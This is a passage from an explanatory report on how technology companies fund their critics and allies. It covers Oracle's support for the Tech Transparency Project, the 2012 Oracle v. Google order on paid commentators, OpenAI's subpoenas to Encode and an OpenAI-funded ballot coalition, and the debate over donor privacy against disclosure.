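Evan Engstrom, Engine's executive director, called the report "funded by Oracle". The Intercept wrote that CfA received "major funding" from Oracle, but gave no amount or source. Ken Glueck of Oracle replied that the company had no involvement in the report and had not known that Engine existed. Someone at Oracle almost certainly did know, because Engine had filed a brief against the company a year earlier. But Glueck himself may not have known about the brief, and his mistake is not evidence that Oracle helped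 with the report.

### The companies TTP leaves out

Writing in about 2022, Heer also asked why TTP had not investigated Oracle or Microsoft. Oracle spent heavily on lobbying, and Microsoft was worth more than Amazon, Google or Meta. In one case, TTP had linked Amazon and Apple to Luxshare, a supplier with reported ties to forced labor in China, without noting that Microsoft also used the supplier. Heer thought limited resources might explain the gaps, since TTP had not published research on TikTok or Twitter either.

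The pattern seems to have continued. The Tech Transparency Project (TTP) says it covers "all the major technology companies", but in September 2026 its website's main menu listed only Facebook, Google, Apple, Amazon and cryptocurrency. The reports it featured from 2025 and early 2026 were about Meta, Google, Apple and X, formerly Twitter. The menu is not a complete list of the companies TTP has investigated, since it omits X, but neither the menu nor the featured reports show an investigation of Oracle or Microsoft.

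The Tech Transparency Project (TTP) has continued to report regularly on Google and to take a broad view of financial ties. *Working the Refs* (2023) counted 44 signers of briefs supporting Google in a Supreme Court case as funded by or linked to the company. One link it described was a law professor's affiliation with an ethics center that had received money from a Google settlement. In May 2024, TTP reported that more than two-thirds of the academics at a congressman's meeting on AI had ties to large technology companies that he had not disclosed.

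None of this proves that Oracle chose TTP's targets. TTP appears not to have scrutinized Microsoft either, although Microsoft denied funding the project, so companies that are not known donors can also escape attention. Consumer platforms also produce evidence that TTP's researchers can collect themselves, such as advertisements and search results, while Oracle mostly sells to other businesses. TTP has shown no visible interest in Oracle under its stated ban on corporate donations, although one might expect it to if Oracle's money had been the only obstacle.

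A donor can also benefit without giving instructions. Jorge Contreras, a law professor whose work Google had helped fund, told the Journal that the company didn't pay people to change their positions but chose people it expected to "say the right thing". Oracle could have done the same with CfA by funding researchers who were already critical of Google.

Emails from CfA or Oracle would help settle the matter, as emails did for some of the professors. The Journal could request the professors' emails because public universities are subject to open-records laws, but those laws don't generally cover a private charity like CfA or a company like Oracle. Their emails would probably become public only through a lawsuit, a leak or their own decision to release them.

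## How other technology watchdogs and campaigns handle company money

In 2012, four years before Oracle confirmed its support for the Google Transparency Project, a judge forced Oracle and Google to reveal some of their payments to outsiders. Since then, some companies and groups have disclosed such payments themselves, and reporters have uncovered others. The cases below differ in who paid, how much and for what, and in who disclosed the payments and when.

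### The 2012 order on paid commentators

On August 7, 2012, after the first trial in Oracle v. Google, Judge William Alsup ordered both companies and their lawyers to name every author, journalist or blogger who had commented on the case and taken their money while it was pending. The legal blogger pj (2012) published the text of the order in *Judge Alsup Orders Financial Disclosure of Ties to Commentators*. Alsup wrote that the lists would help on appeal by showing whether money might have influenced what people wrote about the issues.

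Oracle (2012) named one blogger, Florian Mueller, whom it paid as a consultant on competition matters. It said Mueller had disclosed this himself in April, and that it had hired him after he began writing about the case, not to write about it. Google named no one, according to Courthouse News.

Google maintained that it had not paid anyone to comment, but Alsup had asked a broader question. In *Order to Supplement*, Alsup (2012) explained that payment for consulting might also influence what a blogger wrote, and asked, "should not that relationship be known?" He exempted advertising revenue and gifts to universities, and told Google to try again.

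Google (2012) then listed 13 people and organizations, including the Electronic Frontier Foundation, the advocacy group Public Knowledge and Mark Lemley, the Stanford professor who later helped file Engine's brief. It did not give amounts, which Alsup had not requested, and repeated that it had not paid any of them to comment.

Some entries show that a payment can prove little by itself. Timothy B. Lee, a technology journalist, was on the list because he had interned at Google until August 2010, though he began writing about the case only in 2011. Oracle had singled out the head of the Computer and Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group that Google helped fund, for arguing that copyright did not cover APIs. Google replied that CCIA had supported a brief making the same argument in 1995, before Google existed. Sun and Oracle both belonged to the committee behind that brief.

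Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, wrote in *Google Tries Again to Respond to Judge Alsup's Shill Disclosure Order* (2012) that he learned little from Google's list. He was more curious why Oracle had not added to its own list, and could not believe that it had given nothing to any organization whose employees had commented on the case. Nobody tested Oracle's answer, because Alsup soon dropped the matter. Alsup said that no commentary had influenced his rulings except works he had cited, according to GigaLaw's *Judge in Oracle-Google Case Drops Commentators Pursuit* (2012).

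The order would not have covered Oracle's later support for GTP, whose first reports were about Google's access to government, not the lawsuit. But Alsup's reasoning applies to that support. Like CfA in 2017, he thought readers should know about a payment even if it was for other work.

### Oracle and the Internet Accountability Project

The Internet Accountability Project, a conservative nonprofit, launched in late 2019 to campaign for tougher privacy rules and antitrust enforcement against large technology companies. It refused to name its funders. In February 2020 Bloomberg reported that Oracle was one of them, in a story the South China Morning Post ran as *Oracle funding dark money group Internet Accountability Project to fight big tech*. A report Oracle had posted on its political giving showed that it donated between $25,000 and $99,999 to the group in 2019.

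SiliconANGLE's *Oracle has been outed as a donor for the Internet Accountability Project* (2020) places the disclosure on the group's website instead, but it was summarizing Bloomberg's story, so Bloomberg's version is probably right. The Internet Accountability Project had also filed a brief supporting Oracle in the Supreme Court. Its president, Mike Davis, said the group did not usually discuss its backers but was making an exception to clarify that Oracle had not paid for the brief. Neither he nor Oracle appears to have said what the money was for.

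Even so, the public knows more about this gift than about Oracle's support for CfA. Neither the year nor the amount of that support is known. Oracle could publish those details itself without CfA having to name any other donor.

### The briefs on Google's side

When the case reached the Supreme Court, Ken Glueck, the Oracle executive who had confirmed the company's support for GTP, examined the briefs supporting Google. In March 2020, Glueck (2020) wrote that seven of the 26 briefs came from 13 organizations that received "substantial contributions" from Google. He linked another eight to Google through grants, membership dues, settlement money or the employment of people who signed them. In his view, only two of the 26 represented a meaningful category of interests with no apparent financial or business connection to Google.

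The evidence for the first seven briefs is good, because Glueck used a list of groups that Google itself publishes. His case for the other eight is weaker. He included a brief by 72 intellectual property scholars, although he tied only seven of them to Google money. Two of the seven were Jorge Contreras and Paul Heald, whom The Wall Street Journal had interviewed in 2017. He also included a brief by 17 copyright scholars, and he linked three of them to Google because they had written papers with people Google had funded. That was a broader definition of indirect funding than CfA's own, which was already broad.

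Glueck also wrote that Google employees had created Engine, much as CfA had argued in 2018. The similarity shows how research like CfA's could help Oracle in the lawsuit, but it is not evidence of coordination, because CfA's report was public.

Glueck acknowledged that six of the groups or people who filed briefs for Oracle had received its money, but he didn't name them or give amounts. He said the support was not "substantial", that Oracle controlled none of them and that it had not asked any of them to file. The Internet Accountability Project may have been one of the six. A gift of up to $99,999 is trivial for Oracle, but it could have been a large part of the budget of a group only a few months old. Glueck's totals for the two companies are hard to compare because he counted indirect ties for Google but only financial support from Oracle itself.

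The fullest disclosure in his account came from the Niskanen Center, a think tank that had joined a brief supporting Google. It reported on its website that Google gave it $100,000 in January 2020, the month the brief was filed. The timing alone doesn't show that the money paid for the brief.

### Google's published list

Since at least 2010, Google has published a list of groups it supports, according to Common Dreams (2013). The list gave no amounts and did not define "substantial". It also left out the American Legislative Exchange Council, which brings together companies and conservative state legislators and which Google funded in 2013.

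Google's *Trade Associations and Membership Organizations* (2025) has similar limits. It covers only the largest contributions from the company's US government affairs and public policy team, so money from other parts of Google may not appear. At least six of Glueck's 13 organizations are still on it, including Engine, CCIA and Public Knowledge. Google says on its *Transparency* page that it respects these groups' independence and that supporting them does not mean endorsing all their positions.

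CfA's Tech Transparency Project, which now monitors this list, reported that Google had removed the National Network to End Domestic Violence from it in early 2025, although Google said it had given the group $75,000 in 2024 (Tech Transparency Project, 2025). The network is on Google's 2025 list, so Google apparently restored it. A group's presence on the list is good evidence that Google funded it, but because Google decides what to include and when, absence is poor evidence that it didn't.

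### Groups that name companies and groups that refuse them

FairSearch, a coalition that lobbies against Google, was more open about its members than its money. Online travel companies formed it in October 2010 to oppose Google's purchase of ITA, a travel software firm. Microsoft joined that December, and Oracle and Nokia followed in 2012. The membership showed that Google's rivals were behind the campaign. The amounts they paid are unclear. A public relations firm reported receiving up to €199,999 from FairSearch in 2016, but FairSearch told the Belgian authorities in 2017 that it had received no money or membership fees since 2013. These records don't show who paid the firm.

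The Markup, a news organization that investigates technology companies, disclosed funding from Google's competitors in its public list of donors. The list included DuckDuckGo, which runs a rival search engine, ProtonMail, whose email service competes with Gmail, and the publisher Tim O'Reilly, who signed one of the briefs supporting Google against Oracle. It gave no amounts or purposes, and it did not name the donors behind the New Venture Fund, which also gave to The Markup. Unlike readers of GTP's first reports, readers of The Markup's articles on Google could still take the rivals' support into account.

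Tech Justice Law, a charity that sues technology companies, says on its *Donate* page that it takes nothing from such companies, their foundations or their trade associations. TTP's rule against corporate donations covers every industry but doesn't mention foundations or trade associations.

Tech Justice Law still accepts money from individuals and philanthropic foundations, so its rule would allow a personal gift from a company's founder. Founders often fund this kind of work. Craig Newmark, who founded Craigslist, and Pierre Omidyar, who founded eBay, have supported both The Markup and TTP through their philanthropic organizations. Both websites compete with Facebook's marketplace, and Facebook is one of TTP's main subjects. Neither man necessarily gave for business reasons, but a founder who still owns shares can gain from a rival's troubles just as the company can.

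The same distinction allows a company to deny funding a campaign that its leaders support. Obsolete reported that OpenAI said it had given nothing to Leading the Future, a political fund that spends on elections to influence AI policy. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has backed the fund personally. A rule against company money would not cover his gifts unless it also applied to executives.

### OpenAI's subpoenas to its critics

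In 2025 OpenAI tried to find out whether competitors were funding its critics. Elon Musk, who runs a rival AI company, was suing OpenAI over its plan to restructure as a for-profit business. Encode, an AI policy nonprofit with three full-time employees, had filed a brief supporting some of his arguments. It had also worked on SB 53, a California law that requires AI developers to publish safety information. In August OpenAI served subpoenas on Encode and its general counsel, Nathan Calvin.

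The commentator thezvi reproduced OpenAI's nine requests in *OpenAI #15*. OpenAI asked for the names of everyone who had funded Encode, the amount and date of each contribution, and all documents about SB 53. The Midas Project, a watchdog group that had criticized OpenAI's restructuring, received a similar demand for its funding sources and for documents about the company's governance.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, defended the subpoenas in statements quoted by thezvi and by the Fortune reporter Sharon Goldman (2025) in *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California's AI safety law*. He said that Encode had not fully disclosed its funding and that OpenAI wanted to know whether Encode was working with anyone with a competing commercial interest. He called subpoenas routine when an outside group joins a lawsuit, and said that lawyers normally start with broad requests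 and then narrow them. Ann O'Leary, a lawyer for OpenAI, said the aim was to expose conflicts of interest, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions*.

Calvin replied that Musk did not fund Encode and had never spoken to its staff. He accused OpenAI of using the lawsuit as a pretext to intimidate critics while California was still debating SB 53. Encode refused to hand over any documents, and Calvin said OpenAI never responded. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, said that if OpenAI had just asked whether Musk funded him, he would have answered "man I wish". He said OpenAI had in effect demanded a list of every journalist, congressional office and former employee his group had spoken to about the restructuring. Kwon countered that the Midas Project had campaigned in support of Musk's opposition to the plan.

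Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, was among the critics, writing "This doesn't seem great," according to The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*. In a related dispute, a magistrate judge blocked OpenAI for the time being from seeking more evidence about Musk's offer to buy the company and any role Meta played in it, according to Koenig (2025) in *OpenAI Denied Discovery On Musk's Buy Offer, Meta's Role*.

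OpenAI's suspicion was reasonable in principle, since Oracle had quietly funded a critic of Google while suing Google. But the San Francisco Standard reported that OpenAI had offered little evidence for it. The request for information about Encode's funders fits Kwon's explanation, but the request for everything about SB 53 fits poorly, because most of those documents would have nothing to do with Musk or competitors. Kwon said in October that the evidence-gathering period had ended with most of OpenAI's questions unanswered.

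### A coalition that OpenAI paid for

In 2026, OpenAI's own funding surprised people. On January 9, the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media (2026) and OpenAI announced their support for the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act, a proposed California ballot measure. The Parents & Kids Safe AI Coalition then asked child safety organizations for endorsements. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Pledged $10 Million in Secret Funding*, which cited The Wall Street Journal for the pledge, OpenAI had pledged $10 million to advance the measure and reportedly supplied all of the coalition's money.

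Several organizations said they had not known about the company's role when they gave their support. Gizmodo's *Group Pushing Age Verification Requirements for AI* reports that one nonprofit leader described "a very grimy feeling" on finding out. Futurism's *Open Secrets* calls the coalition a front group and says lawyers working for OpenAI founded it.

OpenAI's support for the measure was public, and an organization that searched for the measure's name might have found the January announcement. But that announcement was no substitute for telling the organizations who was asking for their endorsement. OpenAI had demanded this kind of information from Encode only months earlier.

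The table compares what became public about six of these payments.

| Payer and recipient | Amount | Who disclosed it | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle to CfA | Unknown | Oracle, after a reporter asked | GTP |
| Oracle to the Internet Accountability Project | $25,000 to $99,999 | Oracle, in a report on its giving | Unknown |
| Google to the Niskanen Center | $100,000 | The recipient | Unknown |
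| Google to Engine | Unknown | Google, in a yearly list | Unknown |
| DuckDuckGo and ProtonMail to The Markup | Unknown | The recipient | Unknown |
| OpenAI to the campaign for the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act | $10 million pledged | News reports | A California ballot measure |

### Donor privacy and disclosure

The main argument for keeping donors private is that people may stop giving to a group if the powerful people it criticizes can identify its donors. The US Supreme Court accepted a version of this argument in NAACP v. Alabama (1958). It stopped Alabama from obtaining the NAACP's membership lists because members had lost jobs and faced violence when others learned who they were. The Bonta ruling of 2021 also rested on freedom of association. Reason's *Court Blocks W. Va. AG's Subpoena to Environmentalist Nonprofits* (2026) shows that the issue is still in dispute.

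Those disputes involved demands from state officials, but a company can also subpoena its critics. Thezvi argued that the same freedom of association protected Encode's list of funders. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* lists the subpoenas among the reasons nonprofit leaders are uneasy about OpenAI.

This argument is much stronger for some donors than for others. An individual, or a small company that depends on Google's search results for customers, might reasonably fear retaliation for funding research on Google. Oracle had less to fear, because it was already suing Google and confirmed its support when a reporter asked. CfA could have named Oracle, with its consent, and kept its other donors private.

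The case for disclosure depends on what people do with the information. The groups that endorsed the OpenAI-funded coalition were risking their reputations, and might have declined if they had known who funded it. Readers of a research report have less at stake, but they may want to check more carefully for missing evidence if a rival paid for it. Disclosure can also mislead readers if they dismiss accurate work because of its funder, or treat a remote connection as payment for an opinion.

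Eric Goldman, who had blogged about the case and earned money from Google's advertising service, warned that the lists required by the 2012 order would be full of people whose payments had nothing to do with their commentary. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Tech companies in lawsuit must identify paid journalists and bloggers* quotes him and the journalist Emily Bell, who thought it better for organizations to disclose payments themselves than for a court to force them to.

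Much of the conflict over donor disclosure would disappear if companies published their own gifts. Alsup put his question to Oracle and Google, which had made the payments, whereas OpenAI asked its critics to identify all their funders. A company can list its donations without identifying the individuals who support the same group. Such lists would not include money that executives give personally, and a company could still leave out gifts made through a donor-advised fund or another charity.

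Transparify, a nonprofit initiative based in the country of Georgia, has rated think tanks on how open they are about their funding. It checks whether each one publishes the names of its funders, the amounts they gave and the projects they supported, and awards up to five stars. A think tank with four stars is broadly transparent, and one with three or fewer falls short. In its first round, in 2014, Transparify rated 169 think tanks in 47 countries. Of these, 21 earned five stars, 14 earned four, and the other 134 fell short.

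The ratings depend on what Transparify's reviewers can find. LSE IDEAS, a think tank at the London School of Economics, objected to its one-star rating in 2015 and said its financial details were easy to find online. The stars measure disclosure, not independence or accuracy, so a think tank funded by a single company could earn all five by publishing the details. Transparify itself takes money from the Open Society Foundations, which also support TTP.
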